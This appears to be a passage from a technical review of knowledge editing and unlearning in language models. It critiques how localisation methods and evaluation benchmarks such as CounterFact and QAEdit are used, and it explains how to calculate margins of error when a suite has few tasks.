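Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing is a poor guide to editing but argue that a different kind of localisation is useful. They suspect that tracing favours components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, because it measures effects on the output. Editing those components might stop the model from using the fact to answer one kind of question but leave it available for another. They instead edited the MLP layers that look up the fact.

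Guo and colleagues used three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and two datasets, CounterFact and a set of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers for the sports dataset, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations. They chose the layers over which the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and 2–8 in the other two models. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so they used patching to find the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLP layers that most influence those components.

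They fine-tuned only the chosen components, and also trained on other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects. In the sports data, they assigned a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, or reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf. In CounterFact, they kept facts the model answered correctly with over 50% probability, then edited 16 or 64 at once, or 64 in four batches of 16.

Edits based on nearly all the localisations did well when the test used the same prompt format as the edit. On multiple-choice questions, however, after edits to 16 or 64 athletes, models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited at locations chosen using causal tracing or without localisation. Lookup edits also did best on CounterFact's multiple-choice questions, but their lead was small when the edit changed all of a sport's athletes to golf.

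In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to forget which sport basketball players play. The table gives the share of questions about these players that the model still answered correctly, so lower is better.

| Components trained | Original format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.002 | 0.110 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 |
| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.279 |
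| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 |

Editing the components selected by attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, made the model appear to forget the facts, but the effect did not hold when the question format changed. Training the whole model or all its MLP layers brought the multiple-choice score close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. In this experiment, choosing the lookup layers worked much better than following causal tracing but only somewhat better than not localising at all.

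### How far the robustness extends

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the edited models could relearn the old facts. They retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at components chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for lookup edits. However, in their appendix they describe edits that trained the whole model, all MLP layers or random components as competitive with lookup edits on this test.

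The relearning test separated the methods on only one of the tasks. When the edit changed a whole sport to golf, every model recovered fully, because retraining on half of the basketball players reveals the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the test was too weak to tell the methods apart.

Probes gave further evidence that lookup edits remove more of the old fact. Probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing, but much less often after lookup edits. This advantage comes partly from the method's design, since Guo and colleagues chose which layers to edit based on where such probes begin to succeed.

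"Robust" therefore has two meanings here. Results from two datasets and three models of similar size support robustness to a multiple-choice format. The support for robustness to relearning comes from only one dataset, which has three possible answers, and the benefit over unlocalised training is unclear there. Both datasets consist of short facts about named subjects, so the results don't show whether the same approach would remove a skill or a body of dangerous knowledge.

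### A later test with known storage locations

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights store a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training personal details of invented people into weights they chose in advance, using OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate, random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

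Boglioni and colleagues then applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and measured how precisely each method targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A method they had given the correct weights scored 0.915, and it also leaked the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details. But for numerical fields such as phone numbers, SimNPO, an existing method without localisation, resisted this further training equally well.

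This is some evidence that knowing where a model stores information would make it easier to remove, but Boglioni and colleagues did not test the lookup layers directly. Their models also favour methods that select individual weights, because a method that edits whole matrices can't match a random 5% of weights scattered across the network. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not confine memories to particular places. They also cite a 2025 study in which Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues found no causal link between unlearning success and targeting the parameters that localisation methods select.

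### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Guo and colleagues suggest that editing could be used to test interpretability methods, reasoning that a better localisation should produce a better edit. The 2025 article *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case where this reasoning fails.

The case concerns truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then added a vector to each selected head's output to make the model more truthful. The article first repeated this with the selected heads and with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did much better (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that they encode truthfulness.

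But the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so they may have been poor edits for the other heads. To check this, the article used fine-tuning to search for the best edit at each location. Editing only the selected heads this way made answers about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning across all heads did. Editing random sets of heads often worked just as well.

Editing even a single head could be enough to match the full fine-tuning. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five did, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the other heads are similar, about 200 of the 1,024 would work, though a sample of 24 gives this estimate a wide margin of error. A successful edit at one of them would show that the head can control truthfulness, but not that the model normally represents truthfulness there.

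This case refutes the rule that a successful edit shows where a model encodes a behaviour. The article goes further, concluding that such edits generally provide little or no evidence of localisation. This is right for an edit without a comparison, but an edit is more informative if equally well-optimised edits at other locations fail. In the single-head experiment, 19 of the 24 heads did not match the full fine-tuning, so location mattered somewhat. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores.

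Guo and colleagues compared several locations, but some of their controls were weak. They tuned learning rates separately for lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, then reused those rates for the other locations. Random components, for example, used the rate tuned for causal tracing, so the random edit may have failed to remove basketball facts partly because of its learning rate. Lookup edits also far outperformed whole-model training for 16 or 64 athletes. This is better evidence that location mattered, because whole-model training had its own tuned rate.

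### Tracing rules instead of facts

Most of this evidence concerns facts with one short answer, but a rule has several forms that need to agree. The rule for the geometric mean can appear as the formula √(*ab*), as a description in words, or as the answer 12 for the numbers 16 and 9. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics in all three forms.

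In all four models, tracing effects peaked in earlier layers for formulas and descriptions than for worked instances. The peaks were at layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions and 13–15 for instances in GPT-J, about 3–5 and 12–14 in two Qwen models, and 7–9 and 15–16 in LLaMA-3-8B. The tracing set had 1,000 samples of each form, but these were the same 200 rules repeated five times. Instances also require arithmetic, so their later peak may come from the calculation rather than from where the model stores the rule.

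Wang, Zhao and colleagues used these peaks to design an editor that changes early layers for formulas and descriptions and middle layers for instances. In the table, their "consistency" score measures whether the edited rule holds across all three forms, and their "application" score measures how often the model applies it correctly to numbers. Both are percentages.

| Edit | Qwen2-7B: consistency | Qwen2-7B: application | LLaMA-3-8B: consistency | LLaMA-3-8B: application |
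|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form edited independently | 19.6 | 39.9 | 12.4 | 26.6 |
| All forms, default layers | 82.5 | 50.6 | 42.3 | 35.5 |
| All forms, layers chosen by tracing | 84.9 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 40.4 |
| Same layers, one shared edit for formulas and descriptions | 87.6 | 64.6 | 45.9 | 41.2 |

Most of the gain in consistency came without using the tracing results. In Qwen2-7B, editing all the forms at the default layers raised consistency by 63 points, and moving to the traced layers added only 2.4. The traced layers helped more with application, adding 13.3 points in Qwen2-7B and 4.9 in LLaMA-3-8B.

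Hase and colleagues tested whether traces distinguish one fact from another, whereas this method uses average traces for whole categories of prompt, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the method was compared only with editing a default block of neighbouring layers, so spreading the edits over two separate blocks might help wherever those blocks are. A test with randomly chosen or swapped blocks could rule that out.

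### Tracing and editing diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. An ordinary, autoregressive model writes from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two diffusion models with autoregressive models of similar size: LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were Dream's starting point.

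Causal tracing identified the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token as the main site in all four models. The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair gave with similar confidence. LLaDA's peak was 18–57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

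Park and Jo also compared the average trace with the success of edits at each block of four layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked well in layers beyond the tracing peak. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so agreement between localisation methods does not show that they identify the best layers to edit. In a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT, tracing peaked at the subject's first token, but edits worked better at its last token (91% against 62%). They therefore chose the layers by trying every block of four on 500 CounterFact facts.

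The edits often failed when the new answer was longer than one token, even when the location was well chosen. Park and Jo tested this with 200 facts for each answer length from KAMEL, a dataset with many longer answers. The table shows the share of edits after which the model produced the complete new answer.

| Model | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 4 tokens, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
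| LLaMA | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| Dream (diffusion) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

The editing method optimises the change while the whole answer is blank, but a diffusion model then has to complete a partly filled answer. In LLaDA, revealing one correct token broke 33–53% of the multi-token edits that had worked when the whole answer was blank. The correction includes partly filled answers in the optimisation. It also uses more optimisation steps, but extra steps alone raised LLaDA's score on four-token answers only to 0.39.

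Most of this problem would not have shown up on CounterFact, because about 98% of its new answers are a single token for LLaDA. LLaDA's overall success rate on 500 CounterFact facts was 91%.

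## Testing editing methods outside their usual conditions

Editing methods for autoregressive models score close to 100% on standard tests but much lower when someone asks the edited model a question and reads the whole reply.

### The three usual scores

Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation measures whether it still gives that answer when the prompt is reworded, and locality measures whether other answers stay the same. CounterFact's efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores are versions of these three. Meng and colleagues give a CounterFact record that moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The results in the last column are invented.

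| Score | Prompts | Condition for a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | "Glasgow" is more probable than "Ankara" | 1 of 1 |
| Generalisation | "Gazi University is headquartered in" and one other rewording | Same | 1 of 2 |
| Locality | Ten prompts such as "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in" | "Ankara" is more probable than "Glasgow" | 8 of 10 |

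This record would score 100% for reliability, 50% for generalisation and 80% for locality, and a method's score is the average over all records.

Other tests use the same names for different calculations. On zsRE, reliability is usually the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first. Some researchers define locality as the share of predictions that the edit leaves unchanged, whether or not they are correct, so an unedited model scores 100%. Unedited Llama-3-8B scores about 90% on locality under CounterFact's own rule.

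### Thousands of records, few kinds of question

CounterFact's 21,919 records cover only about 34 relations, such as where an organisation has its headquarters or which sport a person plays. *K-Edit* (2025) counts 34 relations in a 10,000-record subset. All the records for a relation draw on the same handwritten templates. The whole dataset has 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects.

zsRE comes from a 2017 dataset by Omer Levy and colleagues with 120 relations. The sample record that Meng and colleagues print from the editing version has no relation label, which makes it harder to tell how many relations a given test set covers.

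When a claim is about editing facts in general, the number of relations matters more than the number of records. If an editor does well on headquarters and badly on native languages, another thousand headquarters records will make the headquarters result more precise, but they won't show how the editor does on native languages or on relations that the dataset lacks. CounterFact has 21,919 records but only 34 relations, so its sample size for such a claim is closer to 34, and anyone using it should report scores by relation.

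### From editing scores to question answering

Yang, Sun and colleagues (*The Mirage of Model Editing*, 2025) tested whether editing could correct a model's mistakes on ordinary questions. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia websites) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola). They edited each model only on the questions it had got wrong, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model, and started every edit from the unedited model.

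They tested six methods, including MEND, MEMIT and a corrected version of ROME. The other three were FT-M, which fine-tunes the model on the new answer, and GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged. The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. MEND doesn't work with Llama-3-8b, so there were 17 combinations of method and model. The table gives their average scores as percentages.

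| Dataset | Reliability, usual scoring | Reliability, realistic scoring | Generalisation, usual scoring | Generalisation, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

Most of the fall in reliability came from the scoring. Reliability is 56.7 points lower on QAEdit with realistic scoring than on zsRE with the usual scoring, and changing only the scoring on zsRE lowers it by 51.8 points. From CounterFact to QAEdit, the drop is 57.6 points, and the scoring accounts for 40.8 of them.

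With the usual scoring, editing methods score the same on average on QAEdit as on zsRE. A researcher who added QAEdit's questions to a suite but kept this flawed scoring would have wrongly concluded that editing works on real questions about 96% of the time.

The averages also depend on which methods are in the study. Scores for GRACE and WISE fell the most, and without these two methods the average realistic scores would be about 64% on zsRE, 78% on CounterFact and 56% on QAEdit. An editor can also score high on reliability while changing outputs it should leave alone. FT-M had the highest realistic reliability of any combination of method, model and dataset, 91.6% on CounterFact in Llama-3-8b, but its locality there was 13.8%.

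### How the usual scoring inflates results

The most misleading feature of the usual scoring of editing methods is teacher forcing, which gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer when testing whether it can predict the next one.

Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each word of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" is one token. An edited model first predicts "Marie". The test marks this wrong and replaces it with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next word. The model then predicts "Conrad", and after "Wilhelm Conrad" it predicts "Röntgen". It scores 2/3, although it would have answered "Marie Curie" if the test had not replaced its first word.

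The usual test also gives credit for partly correct answers and ignores anything the model would write beyond the length of the right answer. The table applies four scoring rules to three invented replies.

| What the model writes unaided | Correct tokens fed in, share matching | Own tokens, share matching | Own tokens, cut to three words and judged | Whole reply judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie" | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
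| "Wilhelm Conrad Hahn" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 78% | 56% | 33% | 0% |

The remaining difference is that the usual test repeats the exact prompt used for the edit, while the realistic one adds an instruction to answer the question.

Yang and colleagues measured the four effects on 3,000 QAEdit questions in Llama-3-8b. Their separate comparisons form one sequence, in which each row includes the changes from the rows above it. The scores are percentages.

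| Change to the scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual scoring) | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Continue from the model's own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Have a language model judge the answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the reply run until a stop token | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

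Every method except GRACE lost the most when the model could generate past the length of the correct answer. But cutting the reply to that length and teacher forcing both require knowing the correct answer, and teacher forcing also sets the length. Removing both kinds of help accounts for about 31 of the 43 points that ROME lost. GRACE mostly failed as soon as the prompt changed, which suggests that its stored edits depend on the prompt's exact wording.

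The size of each loss depends on the order of the changes. For example, the instruction lowered FT-M's score by six points under the usual scoring, but raised it from 20.2% to 52.8% when replies could run on, because it helped the model to stop.

The realistic score is a better guide to whether an edited model is usable than to whether its weights contain the fact. The judge is told to mark a repeated answer wrong, which is arguably too strict, since a model that writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" twice has evidently learned the fact. Some points were therefore lost because the model didn't stop, not because the edit failed. But other replies went on to add something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and a user can't trim a reply to the right length without knowing the answer.

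CounterFact probably lost less than the other datasets partly because its answers are short. A one-token answer has no earlier answer tokens to feed to the model. Yang and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof of problems in evaluation, so the 38.9% is not an estimate for all editors and models.

### Scoring rules that reorder the editors

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that some editors lose more than others, so the usual scores may not rank them correctly. They compared MEMIT with LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices, and with two editors that leave the model unchanged and put new facts in its prompt. One includes every fact in the batch, and the other retrieves the four most relevant. The table gives accuracy on CounterFact in GPT-J, with 16 facts edited at a time.

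| Scoring rule | MEMIT | Retrieved facts | All facts | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer more probable than the alternative | 86.6 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Share of answer tokens ranked first | 31.2 | 36.5 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| Answer appears in 20 generated tokens | 46.2 | 50.5 | 51.1 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first under CounterFact's own rule, last when the score counts tokens, and third when the score uses generated text. Its ranks were the same in GPT-2 XL. CounterFact's rule compares only two answers, so an edit can pass by making "Glasgow" more probable than "Ankara" even if the model would write something else.

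Searching generated text for the expected answer can count a wrong reply as correct. In one example, the prompt asked where Alcide De Gasperi worked. The model's reply gave the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome, so the search matched "Rome" and marked the reply correct. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that such false matches became more common in replies longer than about 30 tokens. On 24-token replies, a language model used as a judge agreed with the human raters slightly more often than the text search did.

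### A thousand edits in a row

In practice, corrections arrive one after another, and each edit changes a model that earlier edits have already altered. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits from QAEdit and tested them all at the end. Under realistic scoring, reliability averaged about 9% across methods, but only about 3% without FT-M, which averaged 40%. FT-M damaged the models it edited, which got only about 9% of unrelated questions right. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but produced only about 2% of the new ones.

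This failure is also visible under the usual scoring, where the average falls to about 38%. Making the edits in larger batches didn't solve the problem. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once and FT-M when it made one at a time, but neither reached 30% in Llama-3-8b.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, offer an explanation for the collapse of locate-then-edit methods. As in ROME, each edit changes the value for a key *k* from *v*<sub>old</sub> = *Wk* to *v*<sub>new</sub>. In the simplest version of the update, the size of the matrix after edit *n* is

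$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that a larger matrix makes the editor produce longer new values, which enlarge the matrix further. Growth was close to exponential in Llama-3 and GPT-J. To counter this, they rescale every new value to a fixed length measured on the unedited model.

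They then applied all 19,086 zsRE records and 20,877 from CounterFact as edits, one at a time. With rescaling, reliability was 92–97% on zsRE and 90–99% on CounterFact across three models, while MEMIT scored 0–2% on zsRE. AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to protect existing knowledge, did as well as the new method on zsRE in Qwen2.5 but not in the other models. Adding rescaling to MEMIT only delayed its collapse, from about 400 edits to about 1,500.

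MEMIT's scores on CounterFact after the full sequence show another weakness of the two-answer rule. In Llama-3, MEMIT scored 51.0% for reliability, 51.0% for generalisation and 49.0% for locality. A model that ignores the prompt would produce the same pattern, so these scores are not evidence of partial success. If the model prefers "Glasgow" to "Ankara" whatever the question, it passes the reliability test and fails the locality test, and over many records both scores are near 50%. The rescaling method's locality of 60.4% in Llama-3 is poor, because it is closer to 50% than to the unedited model's 89.8%.

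### Consequences and reversed questions

A model that has learned a new fact should also change its answers to questions that depend on that fact. If an edit changes the model's answer for the British prime minister to Keir Starmer, its answer for the prime minister's spouse should change too. MQuAKE tests this with 3,000 questions that need two to four steps of reasoning. According to *K-Edit*, MQuAKE covers 36 relations, so it tests a new skill but on about as few kinds of fact as CounterFact.

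Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT's edits seldom carried over to the multi-step questions in MQuAKE. In GPT-J, MEMIT's accuracy on generated text was 62.9% on zsRE but 15.3% on MQuAKE, where the unedited model scored 5.0% and retrieving the new facts into the prompt scored 21.3%. The gap between MEMIT and retrieval was wider in GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT scored 8.5% and retrieval scored 32.5%. These older models struggle with multi-step questions anyway, so the low scores partly reflect weak reasoning.

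RippleEdits tests other consequences of an edit and checks whether the model has forgotten things it knew. On generated text, the unedited model scored higher than every editor in both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The unedited model had an advantage because the dataset includes questions whose answers should stay the same, and it gets all of those right by design. Averaging these with questions whose answers should change gives an editor credit for doing nothing, so a suite should report the two scores separately.

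The sample records from CounterFact and zsRE contain no reversed questions, so they can't show that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Reversed tests need relations with a single answer in both directions. If an edit gives Grete Stern a different husband, there is one right answer when the model is asked who that man's wife is. But if an edit moves Gazi University's headquarters to Glasgow, there are many right answers when the model is asked which organisation has its headquarters there, so a model that doesn't name the university hasn't necessarily failed.

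### What researchers test new methods on now

New methods still rely on the same two datasets. *HiEdit* (2026) uses zsRE and CounterFact, and so do Liu, Zhu and colleagues in their main comparison. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that these datasets cover only a narrow part of a model's knowledge, but they build their alternative from 2,000 CounterFact prompts. They add noise to the prompts' token vectors and measure how similar the model's final internal vector is before and after an edit.

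On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored 99.6 for reliability on CounterFact and 67.7 on this test. The scores are on different scales, since the first counts successful edits and the second measures the similarity of two vectors. An internal vector can change without changing the model's answer. The test may detect side effects that CounterFact misses, but it doesn't add any new relations.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) comes closer to answering Yang and colleagues. KLOD is a fine-tuning method that stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a threshold, normally 0.85, and penalises changes to the relative probabilities of other tokens. After making 3,000 CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B, the researchers had the model write its own replies to 500 of the prompts, cut each reply at the first full stop or new line, and required an exact match.

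| Method | Edit prompt | Reworded prompt | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 66.6 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 53.0 | 1.9 |
| KLOD, threshold 0.85 | 99.6 | 48.0 | 44.8 |
| KLOD, threshold 1.0 | 99.6 | 61.6 | 19.5 |

The best recent methods have therefore closed the gap on the prompt used for the edit, at least for CounterFact's short answers. They still fail on about 40–50% of rewordings, and KLOD does better on rewordings only by giving up locality. The result isn't directly comparable with the collapse after 1,000 successive edits. KLOD and LocFT-BF, an earlier fine-tuning method, trained on all 3,000 edits together over several passes, which isn't possible when corrections arrive one by one. The test prompts also had no added instruction.

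WikiBigEdit covers a wider range of facts, drawn from real changes to Wikidata, a public database. After 3,000 edits in Llama-3-8B, KLOD scored 99.8% for reliability, 93.1% for generalisation and 56.3% for locality. LocFT-BF scored 99.9%, 96.2% and 35.2%. The trade-off seen on CounterFact recurs on these real updates, though rewording lowered scores much less. Jeong and colleagues calculated the reliability and generalisation scores while feeding the model the correct tokens. They tested free-running replies only on CounterFact, so it is unclear how well the WikiBigEdit edits would score under that more realistic test.

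## Calculating how far results from a few tasks extend

CounterFact has thousands of records but covers few relations. An editor's average score on it therefore looks very precise but could be quite different from its average over all the facts that people might want to edit. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed and worked out how to calculate the likely size of the error.

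### From a few words to a whole language

Language researchers usually test a few dozen words but draw conclusions about thousands. In 1964 the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman complained that many such studies would have little point if their conclusions applied only to the words tested. Herbert Clark took up the argument in 1973 and used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for generalizing beyond the tested words without statistical support.

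Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter draws some nouns and verbs at random, and the nouns happen to be easier. She tests enough people to get a statistically significant result in favour of nouns. A second experimenter draws different words and gets a significant result in favour of verbs. Both results are correct for the words tested, and new participants would probably confirm them. But neither shows a difference between nouns and verbs in general, because both experimenters assumed that other words would have given the same result.

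Brain-imaging researchers make the same assumption about faces and pictures. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, checked 100 randomly selected experiments and found 63 that used a sample of stimuli to support a conclusion about a wider class. The standard analysis allows for differences between participants but not between stimuli. It inflated test statistics by 50–200% in most of the datasets they studied, compared with an analysis that allowed for both.

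In their simulations, adding participants made the inflation worse. With moderate differences between stimuli, the full analysis reduced the standardised effect by 17% for 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% for 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Testing more people measures the response to the same few stimuli more precisely, but gives no information about other stimuli.

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument to tasks, instructions, research sites and anything else that researchers hold constant in a study but don't account for in their conclusions. In a suite for testing interpretability methods, the many prompts are like the participants, and the few tasks are like the stimuli.

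### The variance of a suite's average

Suppose a suite has *k* tasks with *n* prompts each, and *y*ᵢⱼ is a method's score on prompt *j* of task *i*. Each score has three parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + t_i + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the method's average over the whole population of tasks, *t*ᵢ is the amount by which its true score on task *i* differs from that average, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the further difference on one prompt. The average of all the scores is therefore μ, plus the average of *k* task differences, plus the average of *kn* prompt differences. If the tasks are independent random draws, and so are the prompts within each task, the variances add:

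$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{kn}$$

Adding prompts to each task reduces only the second term. The first term comes from variation between tasks, so it shrinks only when the suite has more tasks.

If scores range from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between tasks and 0.30 between prompts of the same task, then the average over five tasks of 200 prompts each has a variance of 0.04/5 + 0.09/1,000, or 0.00809, and a standard error of 0.090. The 95% margin is 2.78 times the standard error, or 0.25. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because the spread between tasks is estimated from only five scores. A suite average of 0.70 would be compatible with a population average from 0.45 to 0.95.

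Someone who treated all 1,000 prompts as independent would pool the two variances, calculate a standard error of √(0.13/1,000), and report a margin of 0.02.

| Tasks | Prompts per task | Margin if all prompts were independent | Correct margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.022 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.248 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.022 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.011 | 0.094 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely changes the correct margin of error, but the incorrect margin would make the result look three times as precise. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 20 tasks reduces the correct margin by more than half.

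To calculate the margin, one averages the scores across prompts within each task, takes the standard deviation of the *k* task averages, divides it by √*k* and applies the multiplier. This doesn't require estimating the two variances separately. In the imaginary comparison of two circuit methods, the new method had faithfulness scores of 0.91, 0.94, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.52. Their mean is 0.82 and their standard deviation is 0.17, which gives a margin of 0.21.

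A spread estimated from five tasks is very uncertain. By the usual formula, an observed standard deviation of 0.20 is compatible with a true one between 0.12 and 0.57. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.50, so the formula is only a rough guide with this few tasks. A value of 0.20 may also be too low. Nadaf's 12 steering tasks had a standard deviation of 0.28, which would give a five-task suite a margin of 0.35.

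### The same pattern in ordinary benchmarks

Differences between groups of questions can also account for most of the variation in scores when researchers test language models themselves. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, gave four models the same kind of question-answering test in several languages. A model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages, while drawing new answers from the model and resampling the questions within a language produced an average standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.5 points. Sälevä et al. recommend resampling the tasks as well as the runs.

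The size of the correction depends on how similar the items in a group are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks whose questions come in groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Grouping is therefore not always a serious problem, but one has to calculate the grouped error to find out.

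The variance formula also helps in deciding how to divide a budget. If setting up a task costs as much as running *c* prompts, the most efficient number of prompts per task is

$$n = \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}\sqrt{c}$$

With the standard deviations above and *c* = 1,000, this is 1.5 × 31.6, or about 47. Even when new tasks take a lot of work to build, it is seldom worth scoring thousands of prompts on each. Finding a circuit may take many more prompts, but those are part of running the method.

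### Five successes and five wins

Some suites record only whether a method succeeded on each task. If it succeeded every time, the variance formula gives a useless margin of error of zero, because the scores are identical. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against margins of error based on the normal distribution for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

A better approach is to find how high the failure rate could be before a perfect record became surprising. As with rewordings, *k* random tasks will all miss a failure rate of *f* with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

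$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Tasks, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A method that succeeds on all five tasks could therefore still fail on almost half of the population. The imaginary researcher's new method failed on one of five tasks, which raises the upper limit on its failure rate to 66%.

Comparisons between two methods have a similar limit. If neither method is better overall, each is equally likely to win on any given task, leaving ties aside. The probability that one particular method wins all five tasks is (1/2)⁵, so the probability that either does is 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625. This is the smallest p-value a two-sided sign test can give with five tasks, so the test can't reach the conventional 0.05 threshold. Six wins out of six would give 0.031. The new circuit method won on four of five tasks, which gives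 a p-value of 0.375.

The sign test ignores the size of each win, so the differences in score are often more informative. For the two circuit methods, these were 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.13 and −0.08, with a mean of 0.034 and a margin of 0.093. Comparing the methods task by task is still much more precise than comparing their two averages, because the standard error of the difference is 0.034 but would be 0.095 if each method had run on its own set of tasks. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because different models tend to find the same questions hard. Even so, the researcher would need about 22 tasks with the same spread for a lead of 0.034 to exceed its margin.

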